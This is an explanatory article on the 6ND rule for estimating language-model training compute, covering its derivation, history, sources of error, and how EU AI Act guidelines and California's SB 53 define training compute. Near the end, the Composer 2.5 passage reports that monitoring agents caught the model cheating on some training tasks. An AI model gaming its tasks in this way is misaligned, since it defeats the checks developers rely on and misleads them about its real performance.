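# The 6ND rule for estimating training compute and its policy uses

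## Why training takes about six operations per parameter per token

The 6ND rule approximates the amount of arithmetic needed to train a large language model by multiplying six by the number of parameters in the model (N) and the number of tokens it processes during training (D). Researchers at OpenAI published the rule in 2020 in slightly different notation. Developers use it to plan training runs, outsiders use it to compare models, and the European Commission (2025) includes it in guidelines that help developers check their models against the compute thresholds of the EU AI Act. The result may be inaccurate for a particular model, and it may leave out computation that belongs to training or include some that does not. Even with a correct total, a regulator may learn little about what the model can do.

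GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI described in 2020, makes a convenient example. It has 175 billion parameters and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, so the rule gives

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10^23 operations.

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) report in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, that training the model took 3.14 × 10^23 operations. The match is not evidence for the rule, because they used the same calculation, multiplying 174.6 billion parameters by 300 billion tokens by six in an appendix. The small difference comes from rounding the parameter count. Checking whether six is the right multiplier requires looking at what the computer does during training.

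### Parameters, tokens and FLOP

A parameter is one of the adjustable numbers inside a model. Nearly all parameters are weights, which the model multiplies by its inputs. A token is a piece of text, usually a word or part of one, and D is the number of tokens the model processes during training, including repeats. GPT-3 processed its Wikipedia text 3.4 times during training, but less than half of its largest source, a filtered crawl of the web. Its D was therefore 300 billion, although the whole collection held about 500 billion tokens.

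A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition or one multiplication. FLOP measure the amount of work and FLOP/s measures speed, but people often write "FLOPs" for both, which causes confusion. Total compute equals the chips' combined achieved speed multiplied by the seconds they run, as the non-profit research group EleutherAI explains in its 2023 guide to transformer arithmetic. EleutherAI expects about 120 trillion FLOP/s from an A100, a chip made by Nvidia. At that speed, a thousand A100s would complete GPT-3's training compute in about thirty days. Some papers give totals in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work a machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s does in a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP, and GPT-3 took about 3,640 of them.

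Training consists of repeated steps, each with a forward pass and a backward pass. In the forward pass, the model takes in text and predicts the next token at each position. In the backward pass, the computer calculates each parameter's gradient, which is how much a small change in that parameter would alter the error of those predictions. The training program then uses the gradient to adjust the parameter in the direction that reduces the error.

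### The count for one weight matrix

A transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, does most of its arithmetic in matrix multiplications. The simplest derivation of the factor of six therefore uses a single weight matrix in the middle of a network. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, from *How To Scale Your Model*, gives this derivation.

Suppose a layer takes in *a* numbers for each token and puts out *b* numbers. Its *ab* weights form a matrix W with *a* rows and *b* columns. For a batch of *t* tokens, the inputs form a matrix X with *t* rows and *a* columns, and the output is Y = XW. Each entry of Y is a sum of *a* products, which takes *a* multiplications and about *a* additions. Y has *t* × *b* entries, so the forward pass takes about 2*tab* FLOP, or one multiplication and one addition per weight per token.

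The backward pass starts at the model's output and works down. When it reaches this layer, the computer already has G, the gradient of the error with respect to Y, which is a matrix of the same shape as Y. The computer uses G to calculate the gradient with respect to W, which it uses to adjust the weights. It also uses G to calculate the gradient with respect to X, which it uses to repeat the process in the layer below, because X is that layer's output. Each of these two gradients takes one matrix product, with as many operations as the one in the forward pass.

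| Matrix product | Result | Entries | Terms in each sum | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XW | output of the layer | *t* × *b* | *a* | 2*tab* |
| XᵀG | gradient of the weights | *a* × *b* | *t* | 2*tab* |
| GWᵀ | gradient for the layer below | *t* × *a* | *b* | 2*tab* |

(The raised T means that the matrix's rows and columns are swapped.) The three products require a total of 6*tab* FLOP, or six per weight per token, with two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. A square matrix at GPT-3's width of 12,288 has 151 million weights, so each token requires about 302 million FLOP in the forward pass and 604 million in the backward pass.

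The count of six is inexact in two ways, and Marius Hobbhahn and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI models, worked out how much each matters. First, the lowest layer has nothing beneath it, so it can skip the third product, and its backward pass takes only as many operations as its forward pass. This makes little difference in a deep network. Second, updating the weights takes additional operations. Adam, the update method OpenAI used for GPT-3, takes roughly 18 FLOP per parameter, three times as many as processing a token. But the update happens once per batch, and GPT-3's batches held 3.2 million tokens, so it adds less than a hundred-thousandth of a FLOP per parameter per token.

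Hobbhahn and Sevilla also checked the ratio on small networks with a profiler, a program that logs the operations a chip performs. They found that the forward and backward passes used the same number of operations in the first layer, and that the backward pass used twice as many in the others, as the algebra predicts. The profiler miscounted some operations, which they corrected by hand, so they do not rule out a mistake. The main support for the factor of two is the algebra, which is not in dispute.

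The figure of six depends on how operations are counted. Chips usually carry out a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one instruction. Some profilers count that instruction as one operation, which would reduce the figure to three. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* (2022) counts it as two, because chip makers do the same when they state peak speeds.

### From one matrix to a whole transformer

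Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, added up the matrices. A transformer is a stack of layers of the same shape, and its width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token between layers. Every layer has two parts. The attention part, through which a token draws on the tokens before it, has four matrices of size width × width. The feed-forward part, which treats each token on its own, has two matrices, one that expands the list to four times the width and one that shrinks it back, for another 8 × width². That makes 12 × width² per layer, and so

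N ≈ 12 × layers × width².

GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, so the formula gives 173.9 billion parameters, within half a percent of the 174.6 billion in the paper's appendix. Most of the difference comes from the embeddings, the tables where the model looks up a starting list of numbers for each token.

Each weight in these matrices takes six FLOP per token, so the stack takes 6N FLOP per token and 6ND over the run. The factor of six, unlike the twelve, doesn't depend on the proportions that Kaplan and colleagues assumed. How To Scale Your Model works through a newer kind of layer, used in the Llama and DeepSeek models, that has three feed-forward matrices instead of GPT-3's two. This changes both the parameter count and the operation count, but the ratio is still six operations per parameter per token.

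The sum leaves out the step in attention where the model compares tokens with one another, which multiplies inputs by inputs and uses no weights. The number of operations this step takes per token grows with the context, the number of tokens the model takes in at once. Kaplan and colleagues dropped it, reasoning that it is small when the model's width is much larger than a twelfth of the context length. For GPT-3, which has a context of 2,048 tokens, that means a width much larger than about 171.

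### How the formula took shape, 2018 to 2022

The factors of two and three are older than the formula. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis better known as "AI and Compute", estimated the training compute of well-known systems, many of them image classifiers. Its appendix multiplies the add-multiplies in one forward pass by 2 FLOP per add-multiply, by 3 "for forward and backward pass", by the number of training examples and by the number of epochs (complete runs through the data). For a ResNet, an image network that needs 11.4 billion add-multiplies per picture, training for 128 epochs on 1.2 million pictures takes about 10^19 FLOP. OpenAI aimed only to be within a factor of two or three of the true value. Where it could, it made a second estimate from the number of chips and the days they ran. For the image classifier AlexNet, the two methods gave 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days.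 OpenAI based the second figure on an assumption that the chips ran at a third of their peak speed, so the close agreement is partly luck.

That method does not use a parameter count. Kaplan and colleagues could add one because each weight in a transformer is used in one multiplication per token. They estimated training compute as C ≈ 6NBS, where N is the number of parameters, B is the batch size in tokens and S is the number of training steps. They left the embeddings out of N because this made the trends they were studying cleaner. They used D for the size of the dataset, which was much smaller than the number of tokens processed in training. A standard run took 250,000 steps of 512 sequences with 1,024 tokens each, or 131 billion tokens, drawn from a dataset of about 23 billion. Using the dataset size in the formula would therefore have underestimated compute by a factor of nearly six.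 In the 6ND rule, D is the number of tokens processed, B × S, as *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) states explicitly.

A few months later, Brown and colleagues, several of whom had also worked on the scaling paper, applied 6ND to 17 models, including some from other laboratories. Their table lists the share of each model's parameters used for each token. This share is 1 for GPT-3 and one half for Google's T5, which uses half of its parameters to process its input and the other half to produce its output. T5's multiplier is therefore three instead of six.

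The now-standard form, 6ND, appears in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), which credits it to Kaplan. The paper uses the rule as a budget constraint. If C is fixed, so is N × D, and doubling the parameters means halving the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues looked for the split that gives the best model. To test their answer, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on roughly the same budget as the older Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. By the rule, Chinchilla took 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP and Gopher 5.0 × 10^23. They also itemised the operations for six model sizes, and each total was within 10 per cent of 6ND, though this checks the rule against another calculation, not a measurement.

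The Chinchilla paper includes embeddings in N, while the Kaplan paper excludes them. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that the two papers used the same approximation with these different definitions of N, which matters for small models, where embeddings are a large share of the parameters.

Epoch AI's 2022 guide, by Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, went back to the method of 2018 and stated it for neural networks in general:

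training compute ≈ 2 × connections × 3 × examples × epochs.

A connection is one use of a weight. An image network applies the same small set of weights across the whole picture, so it has far more connections than parameters, and 6ND would greatly underestimate its training compute. In a transformer the two numbers are nearly equal, and the general form becomes 6ND. The guide's appendix on recurrent networks, an older design, uses 3.5 in place of 3, but the main text uses 3, as does Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the current documentation of its model database. The guide works through the example of the original transformer of 2017. Adding up its layers gives 3.1 × 10^8 FLOP per token for a forward pass. Multiplying that by 3, and by 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens, gives 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. 6ND gives 6.8 × 10^18 if N excludes the tables that look up the input tokens.

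### Why the rule caught on

The 6ND rule requires two numbers, the parameter count (N) and the number of training tokens (D), and a developer chooses both before training starts. The developer can therefore estimate a run's compute in advance, which matters when a run is so expensive that, as Hoffmann and colleagues note, a developer can usually afford only one.

The main alternative for outsiders is to multiply the number of chips by the training time, the peak speed per chip and the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. Utilisation is typically between 30 and 50 per cent in large runs, but developers seldom publish it, so outsiders have to assume a value. Epoch AI prefers to count operations for this reason. For models where it could use both methods, the estimates differed by a factor of 1.7 at most.

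A model's documentation often gives the parameter and token counts that 6ND needs. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) used the rule for every model whose training compute it could not find elsewhere, though for GPT-2 it also had to estimate the token count by comparison with GPT-3's data. *ÜberWeb* (2026) tabulates training compute for open models using only published figures. Qwen3-1.7B, for example, has 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which gives 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP. That is more than GPT-3 took, although Qwen3-1.7B has about a hundredth of the parameters. When a developer publishes neither number, the estimate has to come from other evidence. Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4 relies on second-hand reports about hardware and training time, and the database gives such estimates a margin of a factor of 31 either way.

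### What the rule assumes

The derivation holds under four conditions, and the rule's errors come from breaking them.

- The model is dense, meaning that it uses all its parameters on every token. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of them, and N then has to be the active parameters. *ÜberWeb* enters Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters, at 13 billion.
- The context is short relative to the model's width, so that comparing tokens with one another adds little.
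- Training adjusts every parameter. A frozen weight needs no gradient of its own, so one of the three matrix products drops out and its cost falls to four FLOP per token, or to two if nothing below it is being trained either.
- Each token goes through one forward and one backward pass. Developers often repeat parts of the forward pass to save memory, which can raise the six to as much as eight. In reinforcement learning the model first has to generate the text that it then learns from, and *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), which uses 6ND for ordinary training, counts at least eight FLOP per parameter for each generated token.

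## Where the formula miscounts a training run

Real training runs break all four conditions, causing errors that range from a few per cent to a factor of more than thirty. Long contexts and repeated work make the 6ND estimate too low, while inactive experts and frozen weights make it too high.

### Long contexts

The part of attention that 6ND leaves out consists of two matrix products. In the first, the model compares each token with the tokens before it. In the second, it uses the results to take a weighted sum of what those tokens contain. If every token drew on the full context, each product would take 2 × context × width FLOP per token in each layer, or 4 × context × width for the pair. But a language model lets a token draw only on earlier tokens, a restriction called the causal mask. On average a token therefore draws on half the context, and the pair costs 2 × context × width. This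 is the amount that Kaplan and colleagues list for the forward pass and then drop. The weights in the same layer take 24 × width², and the backward pass triples both numbers, so the omitted work as a share of 6ND is

context ÷ (12 × width).

Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model that Meta released in 2024, has a width of 16,384. The table gives the omitted share for software that skips the comparisons the causal mask rules out, and for software that computes every comparison and then discards the masked half.

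| Training context | Mask taken into account | Every comparison counted |
|---|---|---|
| 8,192 tokens | 4% | 8% |
| 131,072 tokens | 67% | 133% |
| Whole run, with 5% of tokens at the long length | 7% | 15% |

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for this model by 6ND and 4.06 × 10^25 by a more detailed calculation. Meta used the long texts for only about 5 per cent of training. The detailed figure is about 7 per cent above the 6ND figure. Counting the masked comparisons would have put it about 15 per cent above, at 4.4 × 10^25, so the calculation evidently leaves them out. Hoffmann and colleagues count every comparison. Both conventions are defensible, because some attention software skips most of the masked half and some does not.

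The omitted share depends on the model's width, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) mistakenly use its parameter count. They offer 6ND for "some dense large language models", and footnote 13 of the annex defines a large model as one with significantly more parameters than a twelfth of the context length. Kaplan and colleagues compared the context with the width. A twelfth of a 131,072-token context is about 10,900, and Llama's width is only one and a half times that. Llama therefore fails the original test, which is the right result because the formula omits computation equal to two thirds of the weight arithmetic. Any model with well over 11,000 parameters passes the footnote's test, and that includes every language model on the market.

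The slip could matter in practice for small models. The guidelines call for estimates accurate to within 30 per cent, and the omitted attention reaches 30 per cent of 6ND when the context is 3.6 times the width. That is about 59,000 tokens for Llama 3.1 405B, but only about 7,400 for a model shaped like one of Hoffmann's, which has 1.6 billion parameters and a width of 2,048. If a developer trained such a model on sequences of 8,192 tokens throughout, 6ND would be too low by more than the permitted margin, even though the model would count as large under the footnote.

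### Embeddings and small models

A language model has an embedding table at its start and an output matrix at its end, which turns the final list of numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Looking up a row in the embedding table takes no arithmetic, as Epoch AI notes in its table of layer types, while the output matrix takes the usual six FLOP per weight. Some models use the same weights for both. If N leaves out all embeddings, as in Kaplan's definition, 6ND omits the compute used by the output matrix. If the two are separate and N includes both, 6ND counts six FLOP per weight for the look-up too.

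Including or excluding embedding parameters changes the total for GPT-3 by less than 1 per cent. However, *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) found that excluding them causes a large, systematic error in compute estimates for smaller models.

The itemised counts by Hoffmann and colleagues understate this error. Their ratios to 6ND run from 0.99, for a model with 6.8 billion parameters, to 1.10, for one with 305 million. They write that the counts include the embedding matrices, but the ratios match a sum over the layers alone. Their smallest model has 73 million parameters in 10 layers of width 640. With a context of 2,048 tokens, its layers use 151 million FLOP per token in the forward pass, which gives the published ratio of 1.03. The output matrix, for a vocabulary of 32,000, adds another 41 million and raises the ratio to about 1.3, so the formula's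 estimate is roughly a quarter too low. In the 6.8-billion-parameter model, the largest they compare, the same correction moves the ratio only from 0.99 to 1.01, so the formula is still very accurate.

The error is larger still for narrow, deep models. *Don't be lazy* (2025), a study of how to train deep transformers, includes a model with 63 layers and a width of only 256. It has 75.5 million parameters, a third of them in embeddings. Training it on 1.5 billion tokens took 1.25 × 10^18 FLOP by a detailed count, 1.8 times the 6.8 × 10^17 that 6ND gives. For a model with 40 layers and a width of 320, the ratio is about 1.6. Few developers would choose either shape for a product, but researchers often use small models to predict how large ones will behave, and an error that shrinks as models grow can distort those predictions.

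Differences in how parameters are counted seem to explain much of the disagreement between Kaplan and Hoffmann over how to spend a training budget. In Kaplan's fit, the best number of parameters grows with compute to the power 0.73, so a developer with ten times the budget should train a model 5.4 times larger on only 1.9 times as many tokens. Hoffmann's exponent is 0.50, so both should grow by a factor of 3.2. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song trace most of the gap to the definition of N, which excludes embeddings in Kaplan's fit and includes them in Hoffmann's. Embeddings grow in proportion to a model's width, while the layers grow roughly with its cube, since developers usually make wider models deeper as well. As a small model gets bigger, its parameter count therefore rises proportionally faster when embeddings are left out, and fitting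 that count gives a larger exponent.

Pearce and Song took Hoffmann's equation for how a model's error depends on parameters and tokens, removed the embeddings from N and from compute, and simulated models in Kaplan's size range. The exponent relating optimal model size to compute was between 0.74 and 0.78. They then trained five models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters and got 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without embeddings. Hoffmann and colleagues had attributed the gap between their exponent and Kaplan's to how Kaplan's team lowered the learning rate during training. In Pearce and Song's experiments, switching to Hoffmann's procedure moved the exponent by only 0.03, and in the wrong direction. The models they trained were far smaller than those in the original dispute, but the results were consistent with the simulation.

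### Active and total parameters

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward part of a layer with many smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token through a few of them. Using the total parameter count for N, instead of the number of parameters active for each token, produces the largest error anyone is likely to make with the formula.

The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes the necessary figures for its open-weight models. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a successor, V4-Pro, trained on 33 trillion. Most of V4-Pro's parameters are in its experts. Each layer sends a token through six of 384 experts, plus one more that every token passes through.

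| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | 6ND, active | 6ND, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 671 billion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 6.0 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 1.6 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 3.2 × 10^26 |

For both models, the two results fall on opposite sides of 10^25 FLOP, the AI Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk. For V3, DeepSeek's hardware figures show that the result based on active parameters is the right one. Pre-training took 2.664 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips. With active parameters, the formula implies an average of 343 trillion FLOP/s per chip, which is plausible for a chip with a 16-bit peak of about 989 trillion. With total parameters, it implies 6,200 trillion, about three times the chip's peak even with faster 8-bit numbers.

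The Commission's version of the formula defines P as the total number of parameters. The guidelines restrict the formula to dense models, for which this definition is correct, but a developer who overlooked the restriction would overestimate V3's compute by a factor of 18 and V4-Pro's by a factor of 33. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only active parameters for mixture-of-experts models. They apply the same principle to a finer kind of sparsity, in which half the weights in each small block are zero and the chip skips them.

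V4-Pro's compute count based on active parameters is only 3 per cent below 10^25, so the attention computation that 6ND leaves out could push the total above that threshold. The simple correction does not work here. DeepSeek started training with sequences of 4,000 tokens and gradually lengthened them to a million, where ordinary attention would require many times more computation than the weights. V4 avoids this by using compressed attention. In about half the layers, earlier tokens are merged into entries that each cover four tokens, and each new token attends to at most 1,024 of these entries, along with the 128 most recent tokens. In the remaining layers, each entry covers 128 tokens and each new token attends to all the entries.

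The layer dimensions in *DeepSeek-V4* imply that the layers with the 1,024-entry limit add about 9 per cent to the arithmetic with weights for a token that follows a long text. They add less for tokens in short documents, and DeepSeek doesn't publish how many tokens it used at each length. V4-Pro's pre-training may well have passed 10^25 FLOP, but its parameter and token counts aren't enough to determine whether it did.

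### Frozen weights and repeated passes

Developers sometimes train only part of a model, for instance when they add image understanding to a finished language model and keep the language part fixed. A frozen weight takes four FLOP per token instead of six, as Erben and colleagues also note, so 6ND is 50 per cent too high for that part of the model. If nothing earlier in the model is being trained, a frozen weight takes only two FLOP per token, and 6ND gives three times the actual figure.

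Recomputation has the opposite effect. Calculating the gradient of a weight matrix requires the matrix's inputs from the forward pass. Storing these for every layer takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard them and rerun parts of the forward pass when the backward pass needs them. Repeating the whole forward pass adds two FLOP per parameter per token, which turns 6ND into 8ND, an increase of a third.

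*Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022), from researchers at Nvidia, measured how much time recomputation adds on one layer of a 22-billion-parameter model. A forward and backward pass took 19.6 milliseconds without recomputation and 27.2 with it, or 39 per cent longer. The increase exceeded a third because the software overlaps communication with calculation in the backward pass, so the extra forward pass was added to a shorter total. The paper mainly proposes repeating only the attention steps that need a lot of memory and little arithmetic. For GPT-3, this would save 70 per cent of the memory for stored results and add 2.7 per cent to the FLOP by the paper's count. The number of operations a chip performs can therefore be anywhere from 6ND to 8ND, depending on how much the developer chooses to recompute, which is rarely published.

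### The hardware method

Whether an estimate from chip count, training time, peak speed and utilisation includes recomputation depends on which of two definitions of utilisation it uses. Model utilisation counts only the operations of one forward and one backward pass, because it measures how efficiently a developer turns chip time into training, and repeated work should not raise it. Hardware utilisation counts every operation the chips perform, because it measures how busy they are. In a run that repeats the whole forward pass, a model utilisation of 40 per cent corresponds to a hardware utilisation of about 53 per cent. Nvidia's selective recomputation method nearly closes this gap, and the 175-billion-parameter test model reached 51.4 per cent model utilisation and 52.8 per cent hardware utilisation.

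An estimate based on model utilisation is comparable to 6ND, while one based on hardware utilisation also includes recomputation. The European Commission tells developers they need not count recomputation, but its hardware formula uses "GPU utilisation" without specifying which kind. A developer who used hardware utilisation could overstate the legal total by up to a third.

The Commission's example of Model H shows how much a compute estimate depends on utilisation. Model H, a language model with a billion parameters, trained for 370,000 hours on H100 chips. The annex calculates its training compute as 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, using a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 50 per cent. At 30 per cent, the value Epoch AI suggests for large language models, the result would be 4.0 × 10^23. The annex estimates the compute of eight models but uses only one method for each, so readers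 can't compare the two methods on the same model.

Epoch AI made that comparison. The largest gap it found was a factor of 1.7, which uncertainty about utilisation could explain, since 50 per cent utilisation is 1.7 times 30 per cent. The comparison therefore rules out gross mistakes, such as using total parameters for DeepSeek-V3, but is too coarse to reveal an omission of 7 per cent. It can also be circular. Developers calculate model utilisation by dividing an operation count by the number of operations the chips could have done at peak speed, so an outsider who multiplies a published model utilisation by chip time and peak speed only recovers the developer's own count.

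A reliable profiler would avoid the problem, but Epoch AI tried profilers from Nvidia and PyTorch and found none good enough for measuring training. Erben and colleagues regard both methods as approximations, because drivers and compilers can change what the chip does. They still prefer the hardware method for regulation, partly because developers need not reveal the model's design.

### Number formats

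Computers can store a number in 32, 16, 8 or fewer bits, and halving the number of bits typically doubles a chip's peak speed. The number format doesn't affect 6ND, which counts a multiplication as one operation in any format. The European Commission likewise tells developers to count all operations equally. Precision does matter for the hardware method, which has to use the peak speed for the format used in training. DeepSeek trained V3 largely with 8-bit numbers, and its 343 trillion FLOP/s per chip is 35 per cent of the 16-bit peak but 17 per cent of the 8-bit peak. An outsider who assumed 40 per cent utilisation of the 8-bit peak would get 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice the 6ND estimate.

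Some published figures weight operations by precision, so they are not comparable with 6ND estimates. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that, with a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27 per cent of the FLOP per generated token that its predecessor needed. The comparison uses "equivalent FP8 FLOPs", a unit in which an operation on numbers with fewer than 8 bits can count for less than an 8-bit operation.

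Erben and colleagues suggest that the coefficient of 6 could fall to 0.16 for BitNet, a design that restricts weights to about one bit each. They derived this figure from energy use. A multiplication and an addition together take 7.66 picojoules with 16-bit numbers and 0.20 in BitNet, a ratio of about 38, and six divided by 38 is 0.16. But the coefficient counts operations, and using less energy per operation doesn't reduce their number. One-bit weights do allow the chip to replace multiplications with additions and subtractions. Even if every multiplication disappeared from both passes, though, one addition per weight would remain in each of the three matrix products. The count would then be 3ND, almost twenty times the suggested figure.

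## Which computation counts as training

The errors discussed so far concern how many operations each token requires. Estimating training compute also requires deciding which tokens to count in D and whether to include computation spent on other models. Even when 6ND is exact for every token a model learns from, it can omit most of the computation used to develop the model.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies' spending on research and development compute with the cost of the final training runs for their released models. Final runs made up 9.6 per cent of this spending at OpenAI in 2024. For roughly the following year, the share was 12.3 per cent at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at its competitor MiniMax. MiniMax's share falls to about 12 per cent without its video models, whose training compute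 is especially uncertain. The rest of the spending went to experiments, unreleased models and synthetic data (text that models generate for training). Final runs probably account for a higher share of the FLOP than of the spending, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

### Reinforcement learning

In pre-training, a model learns from text that already exists. In reinforcement learning, it first generates its own attempts at a task. A program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer trains the model to make the better ones more likely. Generating a token takes one forward pass, or 2N FLOP, and training on it takes the usual 6N. If the developer trains on a fraction *f* of the generated tokens, the cost per generated token is

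N × (2 + 6*f*).

Suppose a model with 37 billion active parameters generates a trillion tokens and the developer trains on a tenth of them. Generation and training together take 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP, but 6ND for the kept tokens gives only 2.2 × 10^22. If the developer keeps a fraction *f* of the tokens, the total is 1 + 1/(3*f*) times the 6ND figure. It is a third higher if the developer keeps every token, and about 34 times as high if the developer keeps one in a hundred.

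This formula leaves out the compute used to score the attempts. It also leaves out the part of attention compute that grows with context length, which can matter a great deal here. Single attempts run to hundreds of thousands of tokens in *Introducing Composer 2.5*, an account by the coding-tool company Cursor of how it trained a 2026 model.

The gap widens further when the model searches before it acts. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, built in 2017, learned the board game Go by playing against itself, and ran its neural network about 1,600 times to choose each move. Erben and colleagues estimate that generating a move takes 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and training on it takes 10^11, so counting only the training passes would miss more than 99 per cent of the computation. The ratio of 540 is close to the expected 1,600 ÷ 3 = 533, since a training pass uses as much computation as three forward passes.

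Language model developers used to use little compute for post-training, the stages that follow pre-training. Erben and colleagues estimate that training Llama 3.1 405B on example answers took 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1 per cent of its pre-training compute. They also examined Tülu 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built on the same model. Training it to prefer the better of two answers took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/80,000 of the pre-training compute, and helped raise its average benchmark score from 58.2 to 61.2.

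Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that post-training took about 20 per cent of the compute for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025. If DeepSeek-V3's pre-training was the other 80 per cent, post-training took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* still described spending on reinforcement learning as generally small compared with pre-training. In January 2026, *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) attributed major gains in capability to increases in reinforcement learning compute and described the leading laboratories as focused on scaling it.

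Digital Applied, a marketing agency that covered the release, reported that post-training Composer 1.5, an earlier Cursor model, took more compute than pre-training its base model. Cursor had scaled up reinforcement learning 20-fold on the same base model. Applying 6ND to the pre-training tokens would therefore leave out more than half of the total compute. Cursor may not be typical, since it specialises in adapting existing models, and the largest developers rarely publish their split between pre-training and post-training compute.

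Such shares also depend on whether compute is measured in chip time or FLOP. Denain and Wu assume that chips achieve 15 to 35 per cent of peak speed in pre-training but only 5 to 20 per cent in reinforcement learning, because generating text uses chips less efficiently. If a developer divided chip time equally between the two stages and achieved 25 per cent in pre-training and 10 per cent in reinforcement learning, reinforcement learning would account for only 29 per cent of the FLOP.

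### What the European Commission counts

The European Commission defines training compute in two ways. For a model without systemic risk, developers count only the compute that directly contributes to updating its parameters. To check whether a model reaches the systemic-risk threshold, they count a cumulative total that also includes compute used for other work that contributed to its capabilities. This broader measure comes from recital 111 of the AI Act, which covers activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment" and lists synthetic data generation as an example.

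The cumulative total includes the forward passes that generate private synthetic data, even for discarded samples. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, all 100 count, because the developer needed all of them to find those ten. The hypothetical reinforcement learning run therefore adds 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP to the cumulative total. Its contribution under the narrower definition is less clear, because the Commission does not explain whether generating an attempt contributes "directly" to a parameter update.

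Developers can leave out several kinds of work:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible, which may be indistinguishable from other public data
- training a teacher model, whose outputs another model learns to imitate in a process called distillation
- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score attempts in reinforcement learning
- evaluations and other purely diagnostic work
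- experiments that improve the model only through lessons people learn from them
- recomputation to save memory.

The exemptions for teachers and reward models cover only their training. Running a teacher to write private training text still counts, and running a reward model to choose which samples to keep seems to count too.

### Hard cases

Distillation can give very different totals for similar work. In another invented example, a developer trains a dense teacher with 200 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens, which takes 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The teacher then generates 10 trillion tokens, using 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Training a student with 10 billion parameters on that text takes another 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

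| How the developer makes the student | Cumulative total |
|---|---|
| Trains it on the teacher's text and publishes the text | 6 × 10^23 |
| Trains it on the teacher's text and keeps the text private | 4.6 × 10^24 |
| Keeps the text private and starts the student from some of the teacher's weights | 5.3 × 10^25 |

The last total is high because the Commission includes the compute used to produce any existing weights that a developer builds into a model. The three students might perform about equally well, yet the highest total is almost 90 times the lowest.

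There are good reasons to exempt the teacher's training. A teacher can serve many students, and a developer who uses another company's model may not know how much compute went into it. Erben and colleagues cite UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated answers that draws on 17 models, many of them with undisclosed training compute. They see no reliable way, even with full disclosure, to measure how much an auxiliary model's compute contributes to the main model's capability. But the exemption also lets a developer put most of its compute into a teacher it never releases and sell a student that stays below the threshold.

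Composer 2.5 raises several of these issues. Cursor built it on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. During training, Cursor created new coding tasks, some by having an agent delete features from working software for the model to rebuild. Cursor also used the model as its own teacher. Where the model had made a mistake, Cursor added a hint to the context, calculated the model's new predictions and trained the model to make similar ones without the hint.

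Under the cumulative definition, Moonshot's original training counts, as do the private tasks and the extra passes with hints. A separate rule for modified models determines whether a company in Cursor's position takes on legal duties. Cursor also used monitoring agents, which caught the model cheating on some tasks. If engineers read the agents' findings and repaired the tasks, the exemption for lessons people learn probably covers the monitoring. If software automatically removed the affected samples, the monitoring helped select the training data and should probably count. The same question arises when software, rather than a researcher, reads the results of an experiment and chooses the next training method.

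### Other definitions

Erben and colleagues propose a narrower principle for the cumulative total. They count computation that directly updates the final model's parameters and computation that creates training inputs specific to the model's current state. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, is much less detailed. It counts the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

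| Work | EU cumulative total | Parameter-update principle | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Generating attempts used in reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts | Probably counts |
| Generating attempts the developer discards | Counts | Unclear | Not specified |
| Generating private, reusable synthetic data | Counts | Excluded | Not specified |
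| Generating public synthetic data | Excluded | Excluded | Not specified |
| Training a separate teacher model | Excluded | Excluded | Not specified |
| Failed experiments | Excluded | Excluded | Not specified |

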